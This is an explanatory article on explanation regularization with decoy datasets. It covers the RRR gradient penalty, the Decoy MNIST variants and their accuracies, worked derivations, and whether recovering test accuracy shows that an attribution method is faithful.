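# Explanation regularization on decoy datasets: does removing a decoy validate the attribution method?

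## Background: attributions, decoys and explanation penalties

Explanation regularization trains a machine-learning model to base its predictions on some parts of the input and not on others. Ordinary training adjusts a model until it makes few errors. Explanation regularization adds a penalty that grows when the model gives weight to features that a person has marked as irrelevant. A separate algorithm, the attribution method, estimates that weight. Researchers often test the technique on decoy datasets, to which they have deliberately added a misleading cue. If the trained model does well on test images where the cue is useless, the penalty has worked. Some researchers also conclude from such a result that the attribution method correctly measured what the model depended on, but whether this follows is a separate and harder question.

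### Two rules for one training set

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Often more than one rule matches the labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduces a toy dataset with this property, made of five-by-five-pixel images in two classes. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither condition holds. A classifier that checked only the corners or only the top row would be right every time, so the labels give no reason to prefer either rule.

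When two rules fit the training data, it matters little which one a model learns as long as both keep working, but one may fail on new data. Ross and colleagues cite a medical model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of readmission for pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the model treated it as a sign of low risk because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care, which improved their outcomes in the data. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a skin-cancer dataset. About half of the benign images contain a coloured sticking plaster and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can classify a lesion as benign because of the plaster.

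In cases like these, nobody chose the misleading cue or knows precisely how much it helps. A decoy is a cue that the experimenter plants, and it predicts the label in training but not at test time. The standard example is Decoy MNIST, a dataset introduced by Ross and colleagues. Its images are handwritten digits from the widely used MNIST collection, with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. A network can identify the training digits from their strokes, the shade of the square, or both, but only the strokes help at test time.

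### Attribution, reliance and faithfulness

A network might label an image of a 7 as a 3 when the image contains a square of the shade that accompanied 3s in training, as in an example from Ross and colleagues. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the square or messy handwriting caused the error. A feature attribution is an attempt to find the cause by scoring how much each input feature mattered to the prediction. Here the features are the image's 784 pixels, and their scores can be plotted over the image as a heat map. One simple attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which is large where a slight change in brightness would alter the output most. Other methods blank out parts of the image and record the effect, or trace the contribution of a group of pixels through the layers of the network.

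Reliance is a different quantity, and measuring it requires changing the input. An experimenter can repaint the square in the shade that went with the 7s, leave every other pixel alone, and run the network again. If the answer changes from 3 to 7, the network relied on the square in this image, and the average effect over many images describes the network as a whole. This test doesn't use an attribution method. The size of the effect depends on the replacement, because a square in another digit's shade and a black square are different inputs. Experimenters should therefore report which replacement they used.

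Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) use a variant of this test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They show a trained model images that contain only the object, on a uniform average background, and then images that contain only the misleading cue. They subtract the cue-only accuracy from the object-only accuracy, so the result is positive when the model does better with the object and negative when it does better with the cue.

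An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model actually relies on. For the 7 that the network took for a 3, a faithful attribution puts high scores on the square. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They add that it comes in degrees, because an interpretation approximates the model and so loses information. They also distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation seems to people. A heat map that highlights the strokes of the 7 is unfaithful if repainting the square flips the answer. People read digits by their strokes, so the map would look plausible, which would make the fault harder to notice.

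The last component is the mask, which marks the irrelevant input features. For the digit image it is a grid of the same size, with a 1 at each of the square's sixteen pixels and a 0 everywhere else. Dembinsky and colleagues instead start from the outline of the object and treat everything outside it as irrelevant. With a planted decoy the mask is exact, because the experimenter drew the square. In photographs someone has to find the irrelevant region first. Rieger and colleagues did this by splitting the skin images into segments and picking out those whose colour was far from that of skin. A mask records what a model should ignore and contains no information about which features a particular model actually ignores.

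### The training objective

Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Explanation regularization minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$
L(\theta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big\lVert m \odot a_\theta(x)\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert \theta \rVert^2
$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction, $a_\theta(x)$ is the list of attribution scores, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) gives the objective in this form with the input gradient as the attribution. The version above leaves the choice of attribution open.

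The prediction loss $\ell$ is lower when the model answers correctly, and it is the only term that contains the labels. The explanation penalty multiplies the attribution scores by the mask, which removes every score outside the square, and then sums the squared values of the rest. High scores on the strokes therefore add nothing to the penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the prediction loss, and setting it to zero gives the unpenalized model, the usual point of comparison. Training uses the derivatives of the loss, so the attribution must be a differentiable function of the parameters. This requirement excludes some popular methods or forces researchers to approximate them.

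The term with $\beta$ is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters. It makes the learned function smoother and does not depend on the mask. Krogh and Hertz (1991) proved that weight decay in a linear network leads to the smallest weights that solve the learning problem, which suppresses irrelevant weights. A decoy predicts the training labels, so it is not irrelevant in their sense.

A model with just two inputs makes the interplay visible. Let $x_1$ stand for the shape of the digit and $x_2$ for the shade of the square, and suppose that in training both always equal the label. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so the prediction loss cannot choose between them. Weight decay alone picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is one half and one half, and the model then depends on the square as much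 as on the digit. The input gradient for the square is simply $w_2$, so the explanation penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$. If the weights still have to add up to 1, the two penalties together are smallest at

$$
w_2 = \frac{\beta}{\lambda + 2\beta}.
$$

The weight on the decoy is one half at $\lambda = 0$ and one tenth at $\lambda = 8\beta$. As $\lambda$ grows further, it approaches zero and the weight on the digit approaches 1. The training data are the same throughout, and a rule based on the digit fits them as well as one based on the decoy, so it is the penalty that makes the model favour the digit.

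In this small model the attribution is also faithful. Raising $x_2$ by one unit raises the output by $w_2$, whatever the starting point, so the gradient equals the model's reliance on $x_2$. This equality isn't guaranteed in deep networks, because their gradients change from one input to the next.

In Decoy MNIST, painting over the square covered by the mask would work as an alternative to an explanation penalty, but the dataset is only a test bed. Ross and colleagues give two reasons for using a penalty in general. Masks drawn by people may be imprecise, so deleting everything they cover could destroy useful evidence. Altering the masked features also requires deciding what to replace them with, and that decision is different in each domain.

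### Origins

Explanation penalties predate the decoy experiments. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term to the usual loss based on the derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so that small changes to an input would have little effect on the output. They wanted better generalization and did not single out any features as irrelevant. The use of human evidence came from text classification. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used movie reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that justified a positive or negative verdict. They required their classifier to be less confident about a review with a highlighted phrase deleted than about the full review. In 2017, Ross and colleagues combined the two approaches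 in a method now usually called RRR, for "right for the right reasons", which applies a gradient penalty only inside a mask. In 2020, Rieger and colleagues published contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which replaces the gradient with a method that can also score groups of features. This family of methods now has several names, including "machine learning from explanations" (Ghitu and colleagues) and "explanation-guided learning" (Dembinsky and colleagues).

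### Two readings of a successful run

Suppose a network trained without the penalty does badly on digits with randomly shaded squares, but the same network trained on the same images with the penalty does well. This result can be interpreted in two ways.

On the first reading, the attribution method correctly measured the network's reliance on the decoy. Scores on the square were high because the network used the square, and when the penalty pushed the scores down, the reliance fell too. In the founding papers, Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them agree with expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line as well, and Rieger and colleagues write that they are "assuming a truthful explanation method". Both groups assume faithfulness and expect better behaviour to follow, whereas the first reading infers faithfulness from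 better behaviour. Rieger and colleagues make this inference themselves with a set of digits whose colour gives away the class. Test accuracy rose as they strengthened the penalty, and they took this to imply that CDEP had "meaningfully captured and penalized the bias towards color".

On the second reading, the penalty only pushed training towards another rule. This requires networks that use the strokes to incur a smaller penalty, on the whole, than networks that use the square. The scores could misstate the importance of the square in many individual images and still produce this difference, in which case the penalty would have been a useful training signal without being a good measurement. This is a real possibility because, as Ghitu and colleagues point out, researchers increasingly question the assumption that attributions are faithful, and gradient-based scores in particular can change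 drastically while the prediction stays the same.

Dembinsky and colleagues also worry that a penalty may make the explanations look better without changing the model's behaviour. On a decoy dataset, test accuracy would then stay low and the run would count as a failure. The dispute between the two readings concerns runs in which accuracy did recover.

If the first reading is right, the experiment validates the attribution method indirectly, because nobody compares the scores with a known answer. The scores go into a penalty used to train a network, and the experimenter judges them by that network's test accuracy. A direct test would repaint the square to measure how much a trained network relies on it, then compare the scores with that measurement. Indirect evidence is common in this field. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations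 of language models, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against one such proxy, the performance of people who use the explanations, and illustrate the problem with a hypothetical system that displays a heat map over a text. The heat map highlights random content words when the system's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they do better at their task even though the heat map contains no information about how the system reached its answer.

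## How decoy datasets are built and scored

When a decoy stops predicting the label, the accuracy a network loses depends on the decoy, the network, and what the experimenter does to the test images. All three vary between papers, even when the papers use the same dataset name.

### Decoy MNIST step by step

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The digit appears in light strokes on a black ground. Ross and colleagues take a training image of the digit $y$, pick one of its four corners at random, and fill a block of four by four pixels there with the brightness

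$$
s(y) = 255 - 25y.
$$

In the training images, a 0 gets a white square (255), a 3 gets a light grey one (180), and a 9 gets a dark one (30) that barely stands out from the background. The square covers only 2% of the image, but each digit has its own shade. In the test images, both the corner and the shade are random, so a network that looked only at the square would do no better than guessing, with about 10% accuracy.

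The original experiment used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST, it reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test images. With decoys, its training accuracy rose to 99.6% and its test accuracy fell to 55%. In the plain run, which serves as the control, the network lost only about two points on unseen images, so nearly all of the 45-point loss with decoys comes from the shades.

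Still, 55% is a long way above 10%. Ross and colleagues put this down partly to the decoy rule not being simple and the digit rule not being complex. To use the decoy, the network has to find the square in any of four places and tell ten greys apart, while the strokes of many digits are easy to recognize. A rough calculation gives a sense of the balance. Suppose the network judged a share $q$ of the test images by their strokes, as accurately as the plain-MNIST network does, and the rest by the square alone. Then

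$$
0.96\,q + 0.10\,(1-q) = 0.55, \qquad q \approx 0.52.
$$

Real networks may not divide the images this way, and may weigh both cues in every image. But the calculation shows that a network with 55% test accuracy could still be reading many digits correctly.

### One name, several datasets

Later researchers used the name Decoy MNIST for different images. In *Correcting Classification*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021) put a square in each corner and kept the same formula for the shade. They used a Bayesian convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. It scored 98.7% on plain MNIST and 72.5% on the decoy version without further correction.

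Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, departed further from the original by placing a coloured panel beside the digit and swapping the two sides at random. This irrelevant region fills half the image, and the colour of every pixel in it reveals the label. They made the task harder because the existing penalties had all performed about equally well on the corner-square version. Their unpenalized network scored 15.1%.

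Rieger and colleagues and Ghitu and colleagues stayed with a single grey patch in a random corner, but trained other networks on it.

| Version | Decoy in training | Network | Unpenalized test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | One 4×4 square in a random corner | Fully connected, hidden layers of 50 and 30 units | 55% |
| Rieger and colleagues | One grey patch in a random corner | Convolutional | 60.1% |
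| Ghitu and colleagues | One grey patch in a random corner | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 units | 63.9% |
| Bekkemoen and Langseth | A 4×4 square in every corner | Bayesian convolutional | 72.5% |
| Heo and colleagues | A coloured panel beside the digit, sides swapped at random | Fully connected, hidden layers of 512 units | 15.1% |

The last column does not reliably rank the decoys by how misleading they are, because the first three rows use practically the same decoy and still differ by nine points. Some of this may be chance, since the 60.1% is an average over thirty runs with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Four squares should also be easier to find than one, so Bekkemoen and Langseth's network should score lower, yet its score is the highest in the table. They had trained it for only a single pass through the data at that point. They also chose when to stop by its score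 on held-out training images, which carry the same decoys, so a network that had learned the shades would already have scored well enough for training to stop.

The test images differ too. In the original recipe, the test shade is random, so it sometimes matches the digit, and a network that relied only on the decoy would score 10%. Heo and colleagues give each test panel the colour of a different digit, so the same network would score 0%. Their 15.1% is therefore 15.1 points above the score from relying only on the decoy, rather than the 5.1 points it would be under the original recipe.

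Comparing accuracies across versions of Decoy MNIST can be badly misleading. On Heo and colleagues' images, a network trained with a penalty on input gradients scored 72.5%, which happens to be the figure Bekkemoen and Langseth report for a network with no correction on their version. An accuracy on Decoy MNIST can be interpreted only alongside the same network's unpenalized score on the same images, and preferably its score on plain MNIST as well.

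### Other planted cues

Toy Color, the set of five-by-five images with a corner rule and a top-row rule, has no decoy in the strict sense, because both rules keep working at test time. Accuracy therefore doesn't show which rule a network learned, so Ross and colleagues identified it from an attribution, by looking at where the largest input gradients fell. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. That rule may be easier to learn: with four possible colours, the corners can match in 4 ways, while the three top-row pixels can all differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. The dataset does offer a weak check on attributions, since only seven of the 25 pixels are informative about the class and a faithful map of an accurate network has to highlight some of them.

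Iris-Cancer, from the same paper, is a table of 100 rows. Each row joins four measurements of an iris flower to thirty measurements of a breast tumour, and each iris species is always paired with the same diagnosis. The network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows over 350 random splits of the data. When Ross and colleagues removed the flower measurements from the test rows, the average fell to 81%. Removing the cue is an easier test than making it point to a random class, and the tumour measurements are informative enough to keep accuracy well above 50%.

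Rieger and colleagues built ColorMNIST by giving every digit class its own colour and inverting the colours in the test set. An unpenalized network got 0.2% of the test digits right. That is far worse than guessing, because the test digits no longer have their training colours and a network that relies on colour almost always answers wrongly. Unlike the decoy in the corner-square datasets, the colour covers the digit itself, so no penalty mask can mark the misleading colour without also marking the digit's shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to a single colour channel would solve the task, and say they use it because the bias is artificial and its effect is easy to measure.

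The same paper plants words in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews that are either positive or negative. There are three versions:

- Every positive sentence has the word "text" inserted at a random place and every negative one the word "video". Neither word occurs elsewhere in the data. The unpenalized network scored 56.6% on unaltered test sentences.
- The articles "a" and "the" replace each other so that "a" appears only in positive sentences and "the" only in negative ones. This affects 27% of the data, and the network scored 57.8%.
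- "She" appears only in positive sentences and "he" only in negative ones, which affects about 2% of the data. The network scored 64.2%.

The last figure covers only test sentences that contain one of the pronouns. If pronouns are as rare in the test set as in training, getting every one of those sentences wrong would lower the score on the whole test set by only about two points, so the problem would be hard to notice there.

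Ghitu and colleagues added two more datasets in 2025. Decoy DERM adds a small coloured patch to a corner of skin lesion photographs from DermMNIST, a public collection. The patch's colour correlates with the diagnosis in training but not at test time. The images range from 28 by 28 to 224 by 224 pixels, so the dataset also tests whether a method copes with larger inputs. Their unpenalized network scored 50.3% on this two-class task.

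Decoy IMDB uses 50,000 film reviews. In training, every positive review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review gets one of the two words at random, in a random position, so the test changes both the word's link to the label and its position. The unpenalized network scored 50.0%. Earlier work had found that the director's name goes with favourable reviews in the original data, so "spielberg" is not a pure decoy, and the planted copies strengthen an existing link.

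### A cue that nobody planted

Papers on explanation penalties use the skin-cancer images with coloured patches from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) as the realistic counterpart to the planted decoys. The version that Rieger and colleagues prepared has 21,654 images, 19,372 benign and 2,282 cancerous. Bekkemoen and Langseth count patches in 9,209 of the benign images, or 48%.

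Plain accuracy is a poor measure on such a set, because a classifier that called every lesion benign would be right 89% of the time. Bekkemoen and Langseth use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Their uncorrected network's balanced accuracy falls from 81.5% on all test images to 70.2% on the images without patches. The network still finds 90% of the cancers, but it correctly classifies only about half of the benign lesions without a patch.

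An average can hide a failure like that, and researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy as well. They divide the test images into groups $g$, compute the accuracy in each, and keep the lowest:

$$
\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \frac{\text{correct predictions in } g}{\text{images in } g}.
$$

Heo and colleagues group the ISIC images by diagnosis and by whether they contain a patch. Their unpenalized network correctly classified 96.5% of benign images with a patch, 79.6% of cancerous images and 55.9% of benign images without a patch. The average of the three figures is 77.3%, and the lowest, 55.9%, is the worst-group accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues, using a different network, report an average of 82.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 51.7%.

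The performance gap between benign images with and without patches does not cleanly measure how much a network relies on the patch. Heo and colleagues suspect that the images with patches, which show the lesion at a smaller scale, are easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch. Rieger and colleagues noticed rulers beside the lesion in roughly 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones, and found that their networks had learned to use them. A mask of the patches does not stop a network from using the rulers. The collection also has no images of a cancerous lesion with a patch next to it, which would be the most telling test. With a planted decoy, the experimenter can create the corresponding image.

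The meaning of worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Heo and colleagues group their version of Decoy MNIST by digit, so the score (10.5% without a penalty) is the accuracy on the hardest of the ten digits. It does not compare images on which the decoy helps with images on which it hurts. Ghitu and colleagues' unpenalized network has a worst-group accuracy of 22.4% on Decoy MNIST and 48.4% on Decoy DERM. On Decoy IMDB, its worst-group accuracy is 0.1% and its average accuracy is 50.0%. Two different failures could explain these scores. If the groups are the two sentiment labels, the network gives nearly every review the same label. If the groups also separate reviews by planted word, the network could be following the word, which would make it right whenever the word matches the label and wrong whenever it doesn't.

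### What test accuracy measures

Low test accuracy combined with good accuracy on clean images is sound evidence that the decoy misleads the network. This evidence comes from changing the input and doesn't depend on an attribution.

Inferring from a low score that a network still follows the decoy is less safe, because scoring well requires both ignoring the decoy and having learned the intended rule. On ColorMNIST, a network that answered "1" to every image would score about 10%, roughly fifty times the unpenalized figure, without having learned any digit shapes. A low score after a penalty may mean that the network still follows the decoy, or that it has stopped but learned nothing to replace it. The easier the intended rule is to learn, the more accuracy a network keeps, regardless of the quality of the attributions.

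Test accuracy does not measure the quality of an attribution map. Ross and colleagues explained their Decoy MNIST network with both input gradients and LIME, a method that repeatedly changes parts of an input and fits a simple model to the network's outputs. For a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, both methods highlighted the decoy square. Elsewhere the maps differed. The gradients sometimes marked empty places where an added line would turn one digit into another, while LIME marked the main body of the digit. The network's test accuracy is 55% whichever method is used to explain it.

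An accuracy drop can still serve as a check when compared with the attribution maps. On Iris-Cancer, the fall from 92% to 81% showed that the flower measurements mattered to the network. Input gradients were large on those measurements, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Ross and colleagues counted this against LIME, but cautioned that a table of continuous values may be an especially bad case for it. The check is coarse because the drop is an average over many rows and treats the four flower measurements as a block, so it cannot confirm the score of any one measurement in any one row.

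## Penalizing input gradients

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty RRR raised the test accuracy of Ross and colleagues' small network from 55% back to the level it reaches on plain MNIST. Interpreting this result depends on which input gradient RRR penalizes, because a network has several. When the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, the gradient of a probability vanishes, but the gradient that RRR penalizes is at its largest.

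### The loss

For a training set of images $n$ with pixels $d$ and classes $k$, Ross and colleagues minimize

$$
L(\theta) = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .
$$

Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the cross-entropy, a standard prediction loss. The second is the explanation penalty, where $m_{nd}$ is the mask, and the third is weight decay. Their coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ correspond to $\lambda$ and $\beta$ in the general objective.

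Every image has its own mask, which Decoy MNIST needs because the square's corner varies from image to image. If the square is at the top left, the penalty covers only those sixteen pixels, but across the training set it covers all four corners. An image whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators can leave some images unannotated. With a mask of all ones, the penalty shrinks every gradient in the image. In his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) notes that using this mask and restricting the inner sum to a single class essentially gives Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation.

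Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the strokes because a relevant pixel often should have a small gradient. A clear 7 remains a 7 when one of its pixels gets slightly darker, so a good network's output barely changes. Training also needs a target, which is zero for an irrelevant pixel, but no one knows in advance how large the gradient on a stroke should be.

### One training step

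The network processes the training images in batches of 256. For each image in a batch, a training step goes as follows.

1. The 784 pixel values pass through the two hidden layers and produce ten scores, one per digit. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives ten probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct digit.
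2. The program adds up the logarithms of all ten probabilities and differentiates this sum with respect to each pixel. It uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input. The result is 784 gradients.
3. The program multiplies the gradients by the mask, which leaves the sixteen inside the square.
4. It squares these sixteen numbers, adds them up, multiplies the total by $\lambda_1$ and adds the result to the cross-entropy.
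5. It differentiates the combined loss with respect to every weight in the network and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The last step involves a second derivative, because the penalty already contains a first one. If $g_d$ is the gradient at a masked pixel, its contribution to the update of a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\lambda_1 g_d^2 = 2\lambda_1\, g_d\,\frac{\partial g_d}{\partial \theta_i}.
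$$

The last factor is how much the network's sensitivity to the pixel changes when the weight changes. To compute it, *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) treats the forward pass in step 1 and the backward pass in step 2 as a single network of twice the depth, then runs ordinary backpropagation through it.

The penalty needs an attribution for every image in every training step, so attributions must be fast to compute. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues computed an input gradient for a Decoy MNIST image in 0.000045 seconds, while LIME took 1.54 seconds. At those speeds, one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take about three seconds with gradients and 26 hours with LIME. They offer the timings only as a rough guide, but the gap is large enough to explain why they chose gradients.

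### What the penalty measures in a linear model

In a linear softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, the penalized gradient has a simple formula. The score of class $k$ is $z_k = b_k + \sum_d w_{kd}x_d$ and its probability is $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The logarithm of the probability is therefore $z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to feature $d$ is

$$
\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x_d} = w_{kd} - \sum_j p_j w_{jd}.
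$$

Adding this up over all $K$ classes gives the quantity that RRR squares:

$$
g_d = K\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_{kd} \;-\; \sum_j p_j w_{jd}\Big).
$$

The first term in the brackets is the plain average of the class weights for the feature, and the second is their average weighted by the predicted probabilities. The two are equal when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so the penalty is then zero, however large the weights on the decoy are.

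Ross and colleagues chose the sum over classes partly by trial. Gradients of log-probabilities worked better than gradients of probabilities, and the sum gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class alone. In the slides for their conference talk, they also interpret the sum as a distance from total uncertainty, since apart from its sign it equals $K$ times the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, accordingly call this kind of penalty "certainty sensitivity". It measures how much a small change in a pixel would alter the network's certainty.

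With two classes, and $p$ as the probability of class 1, the formula reduces to

$$
g_d = (1-2p)(w_{1d}-w_{2d}), \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)(w_{1d}-w_{2d}).
$$

Both gradients contain the difference between the class weights, which determines how strongly the classifier uses the feature. They multiply it by different factors:

| Probability of class 1 | Factor in the RRR gradient (size) | Factor in the probability gradient |
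|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

A network trained on Decoy MNIST classifies 99.6% of its training images correctly, and it is probably confident about most of them. On images where it is confident, a penalty on the probability gradient would almost disappear, even if the network used only the square. The RRR penalty stays close to its maximum, which may be why log-probabilities worked better. Nearly all of that penalty comes from the less probable class. The log-probability of class 1 contributes $(1-p)(w_{1d}-w_{2d})$ and that of class 2 contributes $-p(w_{1d}-w_{2d})$, so at $p = 0.99$ the second is 99 times the size of the first.

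A small example shows a complete step. Let $x_1$ again stand for the shape of the digit and $x_2$ for the shade of the square, and take one training example of class 1 in which both equal 1. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the differences between the two classes' weights for these features, and let both start at 1, with no bias. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$, and the cross-entropy is 0.127. The gradient at the decoy is $g_2 = -0.76$ and its square is 0.58, so with $\lambda_1 = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.116. The derivatives of the two terms are:

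| Term | With respect to the digit weight $v_1$ | With respect to the decoy weight $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Penalty | +0.064 | +0.296 |
| Total | −0.055 | +0.177 |

Training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its total derivative, so the digit weight rises and the decoy weight falls. Cross-entropy alone would have raised both by the same amount.

The penalty also pushes down the digit weight, although the mask doesn't cover the digit. A smaller digit weight makes the classifier less certain, which also reduces $g_2$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, this effect outweighs the cross-entropy, so the first step lowers both weights. The effect shrinks with the square of the decoy weight, so in this model the digit weight can recover later.

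With ten classes, the scores can be a poor guide to reliance even in a linear model. In a version of Decoy MNIST where the square is always in the same corner, a classifier could use only the square's brightness $s$ and pick the digit with the nearest shade. A linear softmax classifier can do this with the scores $c\,(s_k s - s_k^2/2)$, where $s_k = 255 - 25k$ is the shade for digit $k$ and $c$ is a positive constant. The weight on brightness is then $c\,s_k$. If the classifier gives the digit $y$ a probability close to 1, the penalized gradient is close to $10c\,(142.5 - s_y)$, where 142.5 is the average shade.

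The term in brackets is −112.5 for a 0, whose shade is 255, and −12.5 for a 4, whose shade is 155. The attribution for the square is nine times as large on a 0 as on a 4, and the penalty is 81 times as large, although the classifier identifies both digits by the square alone. The attribution is therefore badly wrong as a comparison of the two images. But the penalty summed over the training set is still large, and it falls to zero if the classifier stops using the square. This kind of penalty can therefore remove a decoy even when the attribution doesn't correctly measure the classifier's reliance on it in each image.

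### Results with an experimenter's mask

Ross and colleagues used the same two small hidden layers in every experiment, with a weight decay of $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$ and, in most cases, $\lambda_1 = 1000$.

On Decoy MNIST they masked the square in every training image. Test accuracy was then 96%, the same as that network's accuracy on plain MNIST. The test squares have random shades, so a network that still relied heavily on the shade could not have scored this well. Others report similar recoveries. *Learning to Look* (2025), a paper on guiding a network's attention, lists 99.0% for RRR and 52.8% for an unpenalized network.

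The experiment compares a network trained with no information about the square with one trained with its exact location in every image. Both the mask and the gradients could have contributed to the improvement, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The Iris-Cancer experiment measures reliance more directly. Ross and colleagues masked the four flower measurements in every training row. Over 350 random splits, the penalized networks had almost exactly the same average accuracy with and without these measurements in the test rows, whereas the unpenalized networks lost eleven points without them. Many splits are necessary because each test set has only about 33 rows, so a single prediction changes the accuracy by three percentage points. Equal averages don't prove that every prediction stayed the same, since some could have become correct and others incorrect.

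When Ross and colleagues masked the corners of the Toy Color images, the gradients indicated that the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule. For each of 1,000 test images, they recorded the locations of the gradient components that were at least 67% as large as the largest one. Almost all were in the corners or the middle of the top row. As the penalty grew stronger and covered more images, the share in the corners fell and the share in the top row rose. The change was gradual, and the network appeared to combine the two rules across a wide range of settings.

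The switch required masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Fifty masks, about 0.2%, were enough if every batch contained some of the annotated images. This condition probably matters because, with only 50 masks, about 60% of random batches of 256 images would contain no annotated image, and the network would train on the labels alone in those steps.

A mask can also reduce the number of labeled examples a network needs. When Ross and colleagues penalized input gradients everywhere except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy on Toy Color with fewer than 100 training images, while an unpenalized network needed almost 10,000. Penalizing the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set passed a certain size. The benefit therefore depends on which rule the mask leaves available to the network.

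They also tried a version without human masks, which penalizes a new network wherever an earlier network had its largest gradients.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers usually choose a coefficient such as $\lambda_1$ by training networks with different values and keeping the one that does best on validation data held out from training. This fails when the validation images contain the same decoy. A network that relies on the square does very well on them, so the procedure would favour a weak penalty or none.

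Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the explanation penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. In the two-feature example, this happens at $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, where the terms are 0.116 and 0.127. The rule requires a mask but no decoy-free images. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), which compares methods that learn from feedback on explanations, repeats the advice.

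Ross and colleagues support the rule with a plot of test accuracy against $\lambda_1$. Accuracy was highest where the two terms had similar initial values, and missing that balance by a factor of ten made no significant difference. They could check the rule on decoy-free test data, which someone with a real confounded dataset would lack. The wide tolerance is reassuring, but the best balance could still differ for another network or kind of decoy.

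The effect of a coefficient of 1000 depends on the scale of the inputs and the state of the network. Dividing all the pixel values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1, makes every input gradient 255 times as large and the squared penalty 65,025 times as large. At the start of training, the network's predictions are usually close to uniform, which makes the RRR gradients small, so the penalty may need a large coefficient to match the cross-entropy in size.

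If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. Uniform predictions are an easy way to avoid the penalty, as the linear formula shows. Ross observed another way on a two-dimensional toy problem with a penalty on all the input gradients. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, the network's gradients went to zero in some regions, usually near the edge of the training data.

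### Limits of the gradient

Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as "necessarily faithful to the model", which is true by definition for very small changes to the input. They also call gradients first-order explanations, meaning that gradients give linear approximations of the network around one input. These approximations may be poor further from that input.

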